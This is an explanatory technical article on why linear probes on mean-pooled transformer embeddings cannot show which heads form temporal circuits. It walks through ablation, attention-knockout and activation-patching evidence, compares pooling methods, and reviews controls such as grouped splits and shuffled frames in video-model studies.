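# Why probes on pooled embeddings cannot establish temporal circuits, and what layer and head ablations add

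## Probes, interventions and temporal circuits: the terms and the claim at issue

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by describing the computations inside it. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models and most video models. Some researchers study how these networks process events over time. For example, to tell whether a door in a video is opening or closing, a model usually has to combine information from earlier and later frames, and researchers want to know which parts of the network do this.

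Researchers can record a network's internal vectors and check what information they carry, or change something inside the network and measure what happens to the output. Recording takes much less work, and many papers that only record vectors still describe what the network does with the information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) criticise this habit across the field in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

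Suppose a researcher runs each of a few thousand clips through a video model twice, once forwards and once with the frames reversed. The researcher averages one layer's internal vectors over all the frames, so that each run yields one vector, and trains a small classifier to predict the direction of play from that vector. The classifier is right 80% of the time on held-out clips, where guessing would give 50%. The researcher concludes that the model has a circuit for temporal order.

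In *Video MLLMs Are Implicitly Early In-Fusion*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built nearly the same test for five video language models (language models that accept video as input). They left it out of their results because the forward and reversed runs of one clip could be split between the training and test data. The two runs had identical averages before the first layer because they used the same frames, but their labels were opposite. A classifier that had learned one run's label in training therefore gave the other run the same, wrong label in testing, and accuracy fell to 7.5%.

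With a clean split, the imagined researcher is right that the average at that layer differs systematically between the two directions. If the averages start out identical, as they did for Zhang and colleagues, something in the layers below must also have made the frames' vectors depend on their place in the sequence. Calling this a "circuit" also implies that the model compared frames with one another, that it uses the direction of play when it answers a question, and that particular heads and layers are responsible. The probe result establishes none of these. For example, a frame's vector could pick up its slot number from the timestamp that precedes each frame in this setup, without any comparison between frames.

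### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and usually a small patch of a frame in video. Each token has a place in the sequence, called its token position. At that position the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers that it updates at each layer. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) gave their main video language model 8 frames of 144 tokens each, so a clip filled 1,152 positions, followed by the words of the question.

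Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream, because each layer adds to it and never overwrites it. Attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) do the adding. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $l$ updates the vector at position $i$ like this:

$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_h a_i^{(l,h)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l,h)}$ is the contribution of head $h$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ is that of the MLP. The MLP transforms each position separately, so any comparison between frames inside the layers has to go through the heads, which move information between positions. Claims about temporal circuits therefore tend to become claims about heads. There can be many heads to consider. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model still used for this kind of work, has 144, with 12 in each of its 12 layers.

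A head computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. It matches each position's query against the keys of the other positions, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)V$$

A position "attends" to another when it gives that position weight. The divisor depends only on the size $d_h$ of the vectors. The mask $M$ is 0 for every pair of positions that may exchange information and $-\infty$ for every other pair, which makes the weight for those other pairs exactly zero. A final matrix maps the result back into the residual stream.

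### Recording and intervening

A pooled embedding is one vector that represents many positions, usually their average. In *Chirality in Action*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) needed one vector per clip to test whether video models distinguish opposite actions, such as opening and closing a door. For most of the transformers without a summary token, they averaged all the output tokens.

They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on these vectors for each pair of actions and measured its accuracy on held-out clips. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard definition, in which a model $f$ turns an input $x$ into internal vectors $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, and a separate classifier $g$ learns to predict a property $z$ from those vectors. A property is decodable if $g$ predicts it better than a suitable baseline. The model $f$ stays frozen, and its original task plays no part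 in training $g$. Belinkov counts this separation among the method's main limitations because it leaves open whether $f$ uses the information $g$ extracts.

Ablation removes one component's contribution while the rest of the network runs as before. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe two common substitutes for a head's output, zero and the head's average output over a dataset. Researchers also substitute the head's output on a different input. In the door example, one would set a single head's output to zero on every clip and count how many more doors the model gets wrong.

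In activation patching, the researcher copies an internal value from one run into another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) applies this method to language models that reason in writing before they answer. Swapping internal states between points where the model was about to mention different candidate answers often changed which candidate it mentioned next. A state from another mention of the same candidate left the mention unchanged 98.2% of the time, and a disturbance of equal size but no particular content changed it in only 0.3% of cases. The final answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped items, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. The experiment was exploratory, and the paper warns against concluding that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped state, but it illustrates why researchers need to state which output a patching result concerns.

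Attention knockout leaves the heads in place and blocks chosen connections by setting additional entries of $M$ to $-\infty$. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) calls blocking all attention between frames "Video Temporal Knockout". Kim and colleagues blocked attention between frames in the first 16 layers of their model and tested it on questions it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 44.8% on questions about which way an object moves. For one clip, the knockout changed the model's answer about a purple sphere's direction from right to left.

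A circuit is a specified set of heads, MLPs and connections that interventions have shown to carry out a computation. In a temporal circuit, the computation depends on order or time. A well-known small example continues repeated text. Given "apple river stone cloud. apple river stone", a language model predicts "cloud". Elhage and colleagues explained this in 2021 by two heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each position with the token just before it. The later head attends to the position marked "stone", which holds "cloud", and raises the probability of that word. Because the account specifies the heads, the link between them and what passes along it, a researcher can test each piece by disrupting it.

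Heads may not be the right units for every circuit, though, and where they aren't, a list of heads is at best a rough description. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a single head often serves several unrelated functions and that some representations seem to spread over multiple layers.

### Two senses of "causal", two senses of "temporal"

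A causal attention mask is a rule of the architecture. It sets $M$ to $-\infty$ for all later positions, so that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, which lets a language model generate text from left to right. "Causal" here refers only to this ordering, and even a network with random weights can have such a mask. A causal effect is an experimental result in which changing one thing, with the rest held fixed, changes another. The Kim knockout measured a causal effect in a model that also has a causal mask.

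The two are easy to confuse in work on video, because the mask makes a network asymmetric in time. Each frame can draw only on earlier frames, so reversing the clip gives every frame different predecessors. The average over frames can therefore differ between forward and reversed play because of the mask alone, even before the network has learned anything about how events unfold.

"Temporal" can refer to the order of events in the input, such as a door being ajar and then shut, or to time as a concept in text, such as a planning horizon (whether a plan concerns next week or the next ten years). These two meanings need different controls. Shuffling the frames is a sensible check on a claim about order, but it makes no sense for a planning horizon. There, the probe may have detected only the words "next week", so the control should use prompts that express the same horizon in other words. Some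 tasks involve both meanings. For example, Kim and colleagues used a question about how many metal objects are moving "when the video begins". The model has to interpret a time word and pick out the frames it refers to, and a probe for one of these abilities is not evidence about the other.

### Huang's ladder of claims

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks claims about a network's components from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution, mechanistic role. Huang applies the ranking to an ablation experiment on GPT-2 but does not define each level, so the standards of evidence have to come partly from other work.

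A correlation requires only that some internal quantity varies with a property of the input. For example, a head's attention to earlier frames might be stronger on forward clips than on reversed ones.

To show that a property is decodable, a probe must predict it on new inputs better than a proper baseline does. Joshi and colleagues would place this evidence on the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which runs from association to intervention to counterfactuals about what would have happened in a single case. Their example is refusal, where a language model declines a request. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but they deny that it shows the layer computes refusal.

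*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of that gap in video research. A linear probe trained to separate forward from reversed clips reached 73.1% at the vision encoder of the model Qwen2.5-VL. In the same encoder, attention between frames in different time steps was 0.0%. Apart from an opening step that blends neighbouring frames almost evenly, the encoder has no means of comparing frames. The probe received the frames' vectors in sequence, so the most likely explanation is that the probe itself compared them.

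Information that is present can also go unused. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) probed a version of the video encoder InternVideo2 for whether a video was playing forward or backward, and the probe reached 81.1% accuracy. They then connected the encoder to a language model through a Q-Former, a common type of connecting module, and trained the combined system on the same task, but its accuracy stayed close to chance.

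Papers do not always limit their wording to this level of evidence. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) write that certain video encoders "internalise the arrow of time". Their evidence is that a classifier on the frozen features tends to switch to the opposite label, such as from pushing to pulling, when the clip runs backwards. This is good evidence that the features carry direction. But the experiment altered only the video and no component of the encoder, so it cannot show which components produce the difference.

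An intervention effect requires a change inside the network and a resulting change in its output. Huang also requires the drop in performance to be larger than for randomly chosen heads and for other heads from the same layers, on data not used to select the heads. Five heads in GPT-2 met this standard on a text-copying task, and Huang claims only the third rung for them.

They fell short of a specific causal contribution because the damage was not reliably greater on copying than on arithmetic. A component that every task depends on will show an effect on any task tested. For temporal order, one could compare questions about which way a door moves with questions about its colour. In patching, the copied vector may carry much besides the property of interest. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports such a case from research on language models' explanations of their own answers. In the model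 with the largest effect, a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of it, so any claim of specificity should include a control of this kind.

A mechanistic role specifies what a component computes, from which inputs, and how later components use the result. Huang suggests activation patching, tests of how a head's behaviour depends on the input, and interventions along particular directions as the sort of evidence still missing for the GPT-2 heads. Claims about circuits belong at this level. Even here, as Joshi and colleagues note, a change in behaviour after ablating a proposed circuit does not show that it is the only circuit that would pass the test.

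The knockouts provide evidence of intermediate strength. In one of the models that Zhang and colleagues studied, blocking attention between frames cut accuracy from 20% to 5% on temporal questions, but only from 27.5% to 20% on questions about appearance. This suggests that the effect is specific to temporal questions, but each group had only 40 questions, so the model lost six correct answers in one group and three in the other. The knockout also doesn't identify which heads are involved.

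The imagined researcher's probe is on the second rung, and the claim of a circuit is on the fifth. A failed probe would not have settled the matter either, because the summary it was given may have removed information that was in the features. In *RESUME* (2026), summarizing separately encoded frames by their average and two endpoints gave the same result forwards and backwards on every clip, while a simple order-sensitive summary of the same features changed on 75 to 86% of clips when they were reversed.

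## Choosing how to pool, and what averaging removes

A simple probe needs one vector of fixed size for each input, which is why researchers usually average over the token positions. If $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$ in some layer and there are $T$ positions, the mean-pooled vector is

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

A sum comes out the same in any order, so at the network's input the average contains no information about the order of the frames. This remains true if the network adds a position vector $p_t$ to the vector $e_t$ of whichever frame is in slot $t$:

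$$\bar h^{(0)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Shuffling the frames reorders the terms of the first sum and doesn't change the second, so the average stays the same. This is true even though a frame's vector changes when the frame moves from slot 3 to slot 5.

### How order gets into the average

Deeper in the network, the average can depend on the order of the frames, and one simple layer is enough to cause this. Suppose there are two frames, represented by the numbers 1 and 2. The network adds a position value to each frame, 0 in the first slot and 1 in the second, and its only layer squares each sum. In the order (1, 2), the sums are 1 + 0 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3, the squares are 1 and 9, and the average is 5. In the order (2, 1), the sums are 2 + 0 = 2 and 1 + 1 = 2, the squares are 4 and 4, and the average is 4.

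A probe could now tell the two orders apart perfectly, although neither frame has received any information about the other. The reason is visible when one expands the square of a frame value $x$ plus a position value $p$:

$$(x+p)^2 = x^2 + 2xp + p^2$$

The averages of $x^2$ and $p^2$ are the same for both orders. The middle term multiplies a frame's content by its position, so its average depends on which frame is where. The MLPs in real transformers don't compute squares, but they are nonlinear and act on content and position together, so they can also make the average depend on frame order. A researcher whose probe detects the direction of play from an average can check for this by blocking attention between frames and retraining the probe. If the retrained probe does just as well, its success is not evidence that the model compares frames.

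The average can reflect the order of the input only if the model has some source of position information, though. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) notes that a transformer with no position vectors and no mask treats every reordering of its input alike. Shuffling the input only shuffles the vectors in each layer, so their average stays the same in every layer. *Patch Attention Wisely* (2026) proves a similar result for time-series forecasting. If the same function produces every token and nothing marks its position, attention that treats positions symmetrically returns the same output for any order.

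Averaging therefore has one advantage for research on time. It prevents the probe from comparing the frames itself, which the probe on the Qwen2.5-VL encoder probably did.

In full-size models, the dependence on order builds up over many layers. *Video MLLMs Are Implicitly Early In-Fusion* compares each frame's vector when the clip runs forwards and when it runs backwards. The difference (one minus the cosine similarity) was zero at the input of all five models. In Qwen3-VL 8B it was 0.0001 after the first layer and peaked at 0.0787 at layer 17 of 36. Reversing a clip changes both a frame's position and the frames that precede it, and this measure doesn't separate the two effects.

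### Two networks with the same average

Even when a probe succeeds, the average cannot show which head is responsible. Two small networks are enough to prove this.

Suppose each clip has two frames, one showing a door open and one showing it shut. The door is closing if the open frame comes first, and opening otherwise. Let $s$ be $+1$ for closing and $-1$ for opening, and let $u$ be a fixed direction in the space of internal vectors.

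In network A, head 1 attends from position 2 to position 1, detects whether the door there is open, and writes $s\,u$ at position 2, while head 2 writes nothing. In network B, head 1 writes nothing, and head 2 attends from position 1 to position 1 and writes $s\,u$ there. (A head can write nothing at a position by giving all its attention weight to a start token whose value is zero.) The networks are otherwise identical. In both, a later head reads the signal from whichever frame holds it, and the network outputs "opening" or "closing".

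If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two frames' vectors without the signal, the averages are

$$\bar h_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(h_1 + (h_2 + s\,u)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big((h_1 + s\,u) + h_2\big) = \bar h_B$$

This holds for every clip. A probe is a function of the pooled vector, so any probe, linear or not, makes the same predictions for both networks, however much data the researcher collects. Ablating head 1 removes the signal from network A, which can no longer answer, but doesn't change network B's answers. The claim "head 1 carries the order signal" is true of A and false of B, so no result from a pooled probe can establish it. Nor can such a result establish that information passed from one frame to the other, which happened only in A.

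Probing each layer separately would help a little, since it would show the layer at which the signal first appears, but it couldn't distinguish heads 1 and 2 if they were in the same layer. Probing each position separately would help more, because the signal is at position 2 in A and at position 1 in B. It would still fail if head 2 wrote at position 2 instead, because the residual stream contains only the sum of what the heads add, so that network would match A at every position.

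Research on authorship offers a partial real-world parallel. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) studied text encoders trained to recognise whether two passages have the same authors. The encoders shared a starting model, training data and training objective. One averaged its token vectors before comparing passages, while another compared passages token by token. In a search task, the averaging encoder found 12.1% of the matching passages within its top 20 results, compared with 48.5% for the token-by-token encoder.

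Linear probes on mean-pooled vectors did not show this gap. They predicted features of style, such as word length and punctuation, with almost the same accuracy in every encoder and layer. For average word length, the probe on each encoder's best layer explained between 57.5% and 58.0% of the variance, even in an encoder that had never been trained on authorship. Because the probes tested only style, it is unclear whether a probe for authorship would have separated the models.

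Kulumba and colleagues then used activation patching and concluded that the averaging encoder determines authorship by about layer 10 and the token-by-token encoder by about layer 16, but I would not rely on those layer numbers.

The paper describes the patch as replacing a layer's entire state, which in an ordinary transformer should restore the original result at any depth. The more reliable finding is that probe scores barely differed between encoders whose performance differed fourfold.

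### Signals that cancel or fade

Averaging can also hide a signal that the network uses. Suppose a head in the door example writes $s\,u$ at position 1 and $-s\,u$ at position 2. The two cancel in the average for every clip, so a probe for this signal on the average performs at chance. A later head that attends only to position 2 can still recover the direction perfectly.

Comparisons between frames easily produce signals of this kind, because a difference can be positive or negative. Suppose each frame after the first stores how far the door has moved since the previous frame, $x_t - x_{t-1}$. These differences sum to $x_T - x_1$, so their average reflects only the net change between the first frame and the last. If the door opens and then shuts, the average is zero, even though the individual differences record both movements.

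Averaging can also weaken a signal without cancelling it. A signal that occurs at only one of $T$ positions enters the average at $1/T$ of its original size. In the video language model of Kim, Kim and Han, which has 1,152 video positions, that is less than a thousandth. A probe can scale the signal back up, but this also scales up unrelated variation from the other positions. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on how readily a small change in the input shifts the pooled vector. For $n$ tokens, the bound for averaging is $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller than the bound for reading a single token. The paper presents this as stability, which is useful for judging an input as a whole, but it is a drawback for detecting a brief event.

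How much do real models lose in this way? Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured one kind of loss in text encoders. Two texts can have similar averages even though their token vectors are spread out quite differently around those averages. The paper scores each pair of texts by

$$(1 - d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$$

where $d_\mu$ is the distance between the averages and $d_\Sigma$ is the distance between the covariances, which describe the spread. Both distances run from 0 to 1. The score is high when the averages are close and the spreads are far apart, which Hara and colleagues call second-order collapse.

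Across 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the mean score was 0.396 for BERT, a widely used language encoder from 2018. It was only 0.018 for GTE-base, a version of BERT trained further to give related texts similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones. The score fell after such training in seven of the eight encoders tested and rose in the other, from 0.242 to 0.313. The worry that averaging causes this kind of loss is therefore mostly unfounded for modern text encoders.

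The result is less reassuring for research on time. A covariance is an average over positions, so reordering the same vectors leaves it unchanged, and the score cannot measure a loss of order. The encoders that did well had also been trained using the average of their token vectors. Hara and colleagues suggest that this training pulls a text's token vectors closer to their mean, though they leave open exactly why. A typical video language model has not been trained this way, so BERT without that training is the closer comparison.

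### Whether the model computes the average

Most language models and video language models never compute the average that a researcher probes. *Video MLLMs Are Implicitly Early In-Fusion* took each model's answer from its scores for the option letters at the final position of the prompt. That calculation does not use an average over all the frames. The average exists only in the researcher's analysis, so overwriting it there cannot change the output.

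To intervene, the researcher has to edit the individual token vectors, and different edits can change the average in the same way. Adding $\delta$ at every position shifts $\bar h$ by $\delta$, and so does adding $T\delta$ at a single position. The probe gives the same result either way, but the model's output may differ because its later heads attend to some positions more than others.

A head that attends equally to every frame averages their values. Such a head may exist in a given model, but the researcher has to find it and show that its attention is close to uniform.

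Embedding models, which turn a text or image into one vector for search and comparison, are the main exception. Many of them average the token vectors of the last layer and use the result as their output, and some image classifiers do the same before their final step. In these models the last-layer average lies on the computational path. Editing it changes the output, and whatever the average has lost is lost to the model too. Kulumba and colleagues express this as an inequality:

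$$I(Y;\bar h) \le I(Y;H)$$

Here $Y$ is the author, $H$ is the full set of token vectors, and $I$ measures how much information one quantity gives about another. As an example, they give two passages with the same function words in a different order, and say that averaging makes the passages indistinguishable. That is true only if order doesn't affect the token vectors themselves. A network with position information can make the averages differ, as the squaring example shows.

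A failed probe is more informative when the model itself pools, because the output depends on the input only through the pooled embedding. But a successful probe still doesn't show which head is responsible. Even if networks A and B used their average as their output, the average would be the same for both, and ablating head 1 would still affect only A.

The authorship experiments also tested a third encoder, which averaged neighbouring tokens in pairs and then compared the pairs. It found 49.7% of the matching passages, about as many as the token-by-token encoder. The large loss came with averaging the whole passage. A researcher working with video can make a similar compromise by averaging the patches within each frame and keeping the frames separate.

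### Splitting the average by head

There is a way to get some information about heads from a pooled vector, provided the researcher recorded more than the vector itself. Every layer adds to the residual stream, and averaging preserves sums. Leaving out rescaling steps, the average at the last layer $L$ therefore splits exactly into parts:

$$\bar h^{(L)} = \bar h^{(0)} + \sum_{l,h}\bar a^{(l,h)} + \sum_{l}\bar m^{(l)}$$

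$\bar a^{(l,h)}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, averaged over positions, and $\bar m^{(l)}$ is the same average for that layer's MLP. If the probe is linear with weights $w$, $w\cdot\bar a^{(l,h)}$ is that head's contribution to the probe's score. In the door example, this would credit head 1 in network A and head 2 in network B.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) automates the calculation for a range of image transformers, including designs that average their tokens at the end. The calculation requires each component's output from the run, which can't be recovered from the stored average because many different sets of contributions add up to the same total.

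The shares also cover only direct contributions. Suppose an early head computes the direction of the door, and a later head copies the result into the direction that the probe measures. The contribution then counts entirely toward the later head's share, and the early head's share may be zero even though the signal would disappear without that head. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave these indirect contributions to future work.

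*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages over a dataset, and accuracy on image classification fell by only about 1 to 3 percentage points. The later attention layers still received the MLPs' normal output, which preserved the MLPs' indirect effects, so the small drop does not show that CLIP hardly needs its MLPs.

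When the model doesn't pool, the weights $w$ come from the researcher's probe, so a head with a large share of the probe's score may have little effect on the model's answer. The shares are most useful for choosing which heads to ablate first, because computing them takes little compute.

### Mean, last-token, max and attention pooling

The table compares common alternatives to mean pooling by whether reordering the same vectors would change the result, which matters for any claim about order.

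| Method | Pooled vector | Changes if the same vectors swap places? | Main risk in research on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all positions | No | Signals cancel or fade |
| Last token | Vector at the final position | Yes | The last frame's content gives the answer away |
| Max | Largest value in each dimension | No | A single outlier decides the result |
| Attention | Weighted average with learned weights | Only if the weights depend on position | The probe selects positions that the model ignores |

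The last token is a natural choice for a language model with a causal mask, since the final position can draw on everything before it and the model predicts the next token there. In a video encoder without such a mask, the last token is often just a patch in the corner of the last frame. A probe that reads from the last frame can also get the direction of motion right from that frame alone. For example, if a clip ends with an open door, the door was probably opening.

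Attention pooling lets the probe learn which positions to weight. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) argues that ordinary linear probes underrate image models whose information is spread over many patches, and finds that learned weights do better. The research group EleutherAI has built attention probes for language models that include a learned preference for earlier or later positions. For testing temporal claims, it is better to leave this preference out, because a probe that has it could detect order by itself by favouring late frames, even if the frame vectors contained only each frame's content.

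No pooling method is best for every task. EleutherAI tested probes on two small models from Google's Gemma family. Mean pooling generally beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another, and attention probes mostly did about as well as the better of the two. Ennadir and colleagues found larger gaps with frozen models. GPT-2 sorted banking queries by topic with 86.5% accuracy using the mean and 45.5% using the last token. When the task was to predict the next word of a story, the correct token was among the top ten 38.8% of the time with the mean and 84.6% with the last token.

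Some of these differences come from how well the probe was trained. For series of equal length, the sum of the token vectors is the average multiplied by a constant, so the two contain the same information. But on a dataset of heartbeat recordings, Ennadir and colleagues measured 80.4% accuracy with the sum and 65.2% with the average, using the smallest version of the time-series model MOMENT. They attribute such gaps to the larger size of the summed vectors, which speeds up learning when the training settings are fixed. The average scored the same with all three sizes of MOMENT, which suggests that the classifier gave every recording the same answer. A low score may therefore reflect a badly fitted probe and be weak evidence about the model.

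The choice of pooling can also change a conclusion about layers or learning. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examines models told not to mention a concept. With last-token pooling, the concept was easier to detect only briefly, in early layers, but with mean pooling the effect persisted through nearly the whole network. One likely reason is that the mean includes the words of the instruction that name the concept.

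In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) trained probes to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. They then trained BERT further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In the upper half of the network, the probes improved by 4.73 percentage points when they used the first token's vector, but by only 1.45 points when they used the mean. Part of the first-token improvement may have come from information already present elsewhere in the sentence becoming available at that token, so the first-token result alone could overstate how much BERT had learned about word order.

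Using the same kind of pooling to train and test the probe also matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, applied them to every token and kept the highest score. This did worse than using the last token alone in every case. The paper notes that this result is about transferring a direction from one position to others, and that directions fitted on all tokens might have done better.

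"Max pooling" is ambiguous. Some researchers take the largest value in each dimension across tokens and then apply the probe, while others, as in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), apply the probe to every token and take the largest score. The order doesn't matter when averaging with a linear probe, but it generally does when taking the maximum, so a paper needs to specify which procedure it used.

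More elaborate summaries don't necessarily solve the problem. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) includes probes on the covariance of the token vectors, which retains how the dimensions vary together across a text. But in the example of the cancelling signals, reversing the clip only swaps the order of $s\,u$ and $-s\,u$, which leaves their covariance unchanged. A researcher who stores the vectors frame by frame doesn't have to guess in advance which summary will preserve the signal, and can still compute any of these pooled vectors later.

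## Running a probe on pooled embeddings and checking it for temporal content

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, tested whether the internal vectors of video models distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones, such as a ball passing through a wall. Their study is useful for understanding pooled probing because they compared pooled probes with a stronger kind, repeated the tests on shuffled clips and reported how much each step reduced performance.

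The study used six models. Three are versions of V-JEPA, which learns by predicting a representation of the hidden parts of a video. Two are versions of VideoMAE, which learns by reconstructing the hidden patches themselves. The last, LTX-Video, generates video by removing noise step by step.

One of the two benchmarks, IntPhys2, consists of scenes with four clips each, two possible and two impossible. A probe gets credit for a scene only if it rates both possible clips above both impossible ones, which random ratings would achieve one time in six. The other, Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), consists of pairs of similar-looking clips with opposite answers. Its score, pair consistency, is the share of pairs in which the probe gets both clips right. Guessing independently on each clip would score 25%, but a probe that can't distinguish the two clips gives them the same answer and scores zero.

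### Choosing layers and averaging the tokens

Punzo and colleagues recorded vectors at about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each model's depth. This allows comparisons between a 24-layer model and a 48-layer one, but it can't isolate a single layer, because the recorded layers are too far apart (ten layers in a 40-layer model).

Researchers who probe many layers and report the highest test score will somewhat overstate how well the probe performs, since some layers do well on the test clips by luck. It is better to choose the layer on validation data and then report its test score. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, chose among 39 combinations of layer and token position in this way.

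Punzo and colleagues averaged all of a clip's tokens at each recorded layer for their linear and MLP probes, because some of the models lack a comparable summary token. In V-JEPA and VideoMAE, each token covers a patch of two consecutive frames, so the average can preserve the order within each pair of frames even before the first layer. A probe that detects this order is not evidence of what the later layers do.

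### Splitting the data by source clip

The four clips of an IntPhys2 scene share a setting, so Punzo and colleagues put all four in the same split (training, validation or test). They also kept each MVP pair together. Otherwise, the probe could learn what a scene looks like in training and then be tested on the same scene.

The abandoned direction-of-play probe in *Video MLLMs Are Implicitly Early In-Fusion* shows how much a careless split can distort a probe's results. It used 120 clips and five-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. The split balanced the two labels but did not group examples by clip.

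For about four fifths of the test examples, the same clip played the other way was therefore in the training data. Before the first layer, where the two averages are the same, a classifier that has memorised its training data gets all of these wrong. For the remaining fifth, both versions are in the test part. The classifier has to give them the same answer, and exactly one of them is right. Its expected accuracy is

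$$\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot 0+\tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}=10\%$$

which is close to the observed 7.5%. In deeper layers the two versions are no longer identical, but they still resemble each other much more than they resemble other clips. Even at its peak, accuracy stayed between 20.4% and 30.0%.

This error was easy to notice because the accuracy was far below chance. More often, related examples share a label, for instance when a researcher cuts several segments from one video of a closing door. The probe then scores higher by memorising the video, and the accuracy does not reveal the error.

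The released code now keeps both versions of a video in the same fold and probes the difference between their averages, though the paper gives no results from the corrected probe. (Its attention knockouts don't depend on the probe, so the error doesn't affect them.)

With a grouped split, a probe on the averages before the first layer should be exactly 50% accurate, because it gives the same answer for both versions of each clip. Any other accuracy indicates a mistake, unless the model merges neighbouring frames into one token, as V-JEPA does.

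### Comparing linear probes with stronger ones

A linear probe multiplies each number in the averaged vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. An MLP probe takes the same kind of average but has extra layers, so it can also use information that a weighted sum misses. The attentive probe in this study receives all the tokens separately. One attention layer mixes information between the tokens, and a second combines them for the final classification.

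On MVP, V-JEPA's pair consistency was 47.5% with the linear probe, 87.7% with the MLP probe and 95.0% with the attentive probe. About 40 points of this 47.5-point increase came from replacing the linear probe with the MLP probe. Both receive only an average, so the attentive probe's access to the sequence of frames doesn't explain most of the increase. Most of the information was already in V-JEPA's averages, in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

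The last 7 points could come from the attentive probe's ability to compare frames, its ability to concentrate on a small object that the average dilutes, or its greater capacity in general. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that this capacity limits how far they can credit the probe's gains to temporal modelling.

Their results on shuffled clips support this caution. The table gives pair consistency on MVP with the frames in order and shuffled, calculated from the reported drops. The scores come from a single training run, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

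| Model | Linear: in order → shuffled | MLP: in order → shuffled | Attentive: in order → shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.7% → 34.8% | 87.3% → 38.9% | 95.1% → 72.1% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 48.5% → 30.9% | 86.8% → 40.4% | 94.0% → 64.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 42.3% → 27.3% | 70.8% → 36.0% | 94.9% → 81.2% |
| VideoMAE | 37.5% → 29.4% | 64.4% → 39.1% | 92.0% → 69.8% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 37.7% → 28.1% | 66.1% → 36.9% | 91.1% → 56.7% |
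| LTX-Video | 50.6% → 24.6% | 68.9% → 29.3% | 84.2% → 35.0% |

For V-JEPA 2.1 and VideoMAE, the attentive probe scored higher on shuffled clips than the MLP probe did on correctly ordered clips, so much of the attentive probe's advantage in these models must come from something other than frame order. But in LTX-Video, shuffling removed more than half of the attentive probe's score.

Stronger probes did not always do better on IntPhys2. V-JEPA scored 48.4% with the linear probe, 45.8% with the MLP probe and 64.7% with the attentive probe. The test set had only 51 scenes, so each scene accounts for about two points and small differences are weak evidence that one probe is better.

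### Shuffled clips and repeated frames

Punzo and colleagues ran two temporal controls, changing the clips but not the model or the trained probe. They shuffled the frames in one control and repeated one randomly chosen frame for the whole clip in the other.

Repeating one frame tests whether a static cue, such as a different background in the impossible clips, explains the score. On MVP, this control lowered the MLP probes' scores by 58 to 87 points, with V-JEPA's falling from 87.3% to zero. Scores can fall below the guessing rate because, without motion, the two clips in a pair can look nearly the same, so the probe gives both the same answer and gets one wrong.

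Shuffling the frames tests whether a probe needs them in order. It lowered the MLP probes' scores on MVP by between 25 and 48 points, so their success depended substantially on frame order. On IntPhys2, shuffling did not lower the scores of V-JEPA 2.1's linear and attentive probes, but repeating one frame lowered them by 25.5 and 45.1 points, respectively. These two probes seem to have needed several frames, but not in order. For example, if a ball is red in some frames and blue in others, something impossible has probably happened, whichever colour came first.

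A probe's score can stay the same after the frames are shuffled even if the averaged embeddings change. V-JEPA 2.1's linear probe solved 18 of the 51 scenes both before and after shuffling, but they may not have been the same 18. An MLP probe on the same model's averaged embeddings solved five fewer scenes after shuffling, so frame order did affect the averages.

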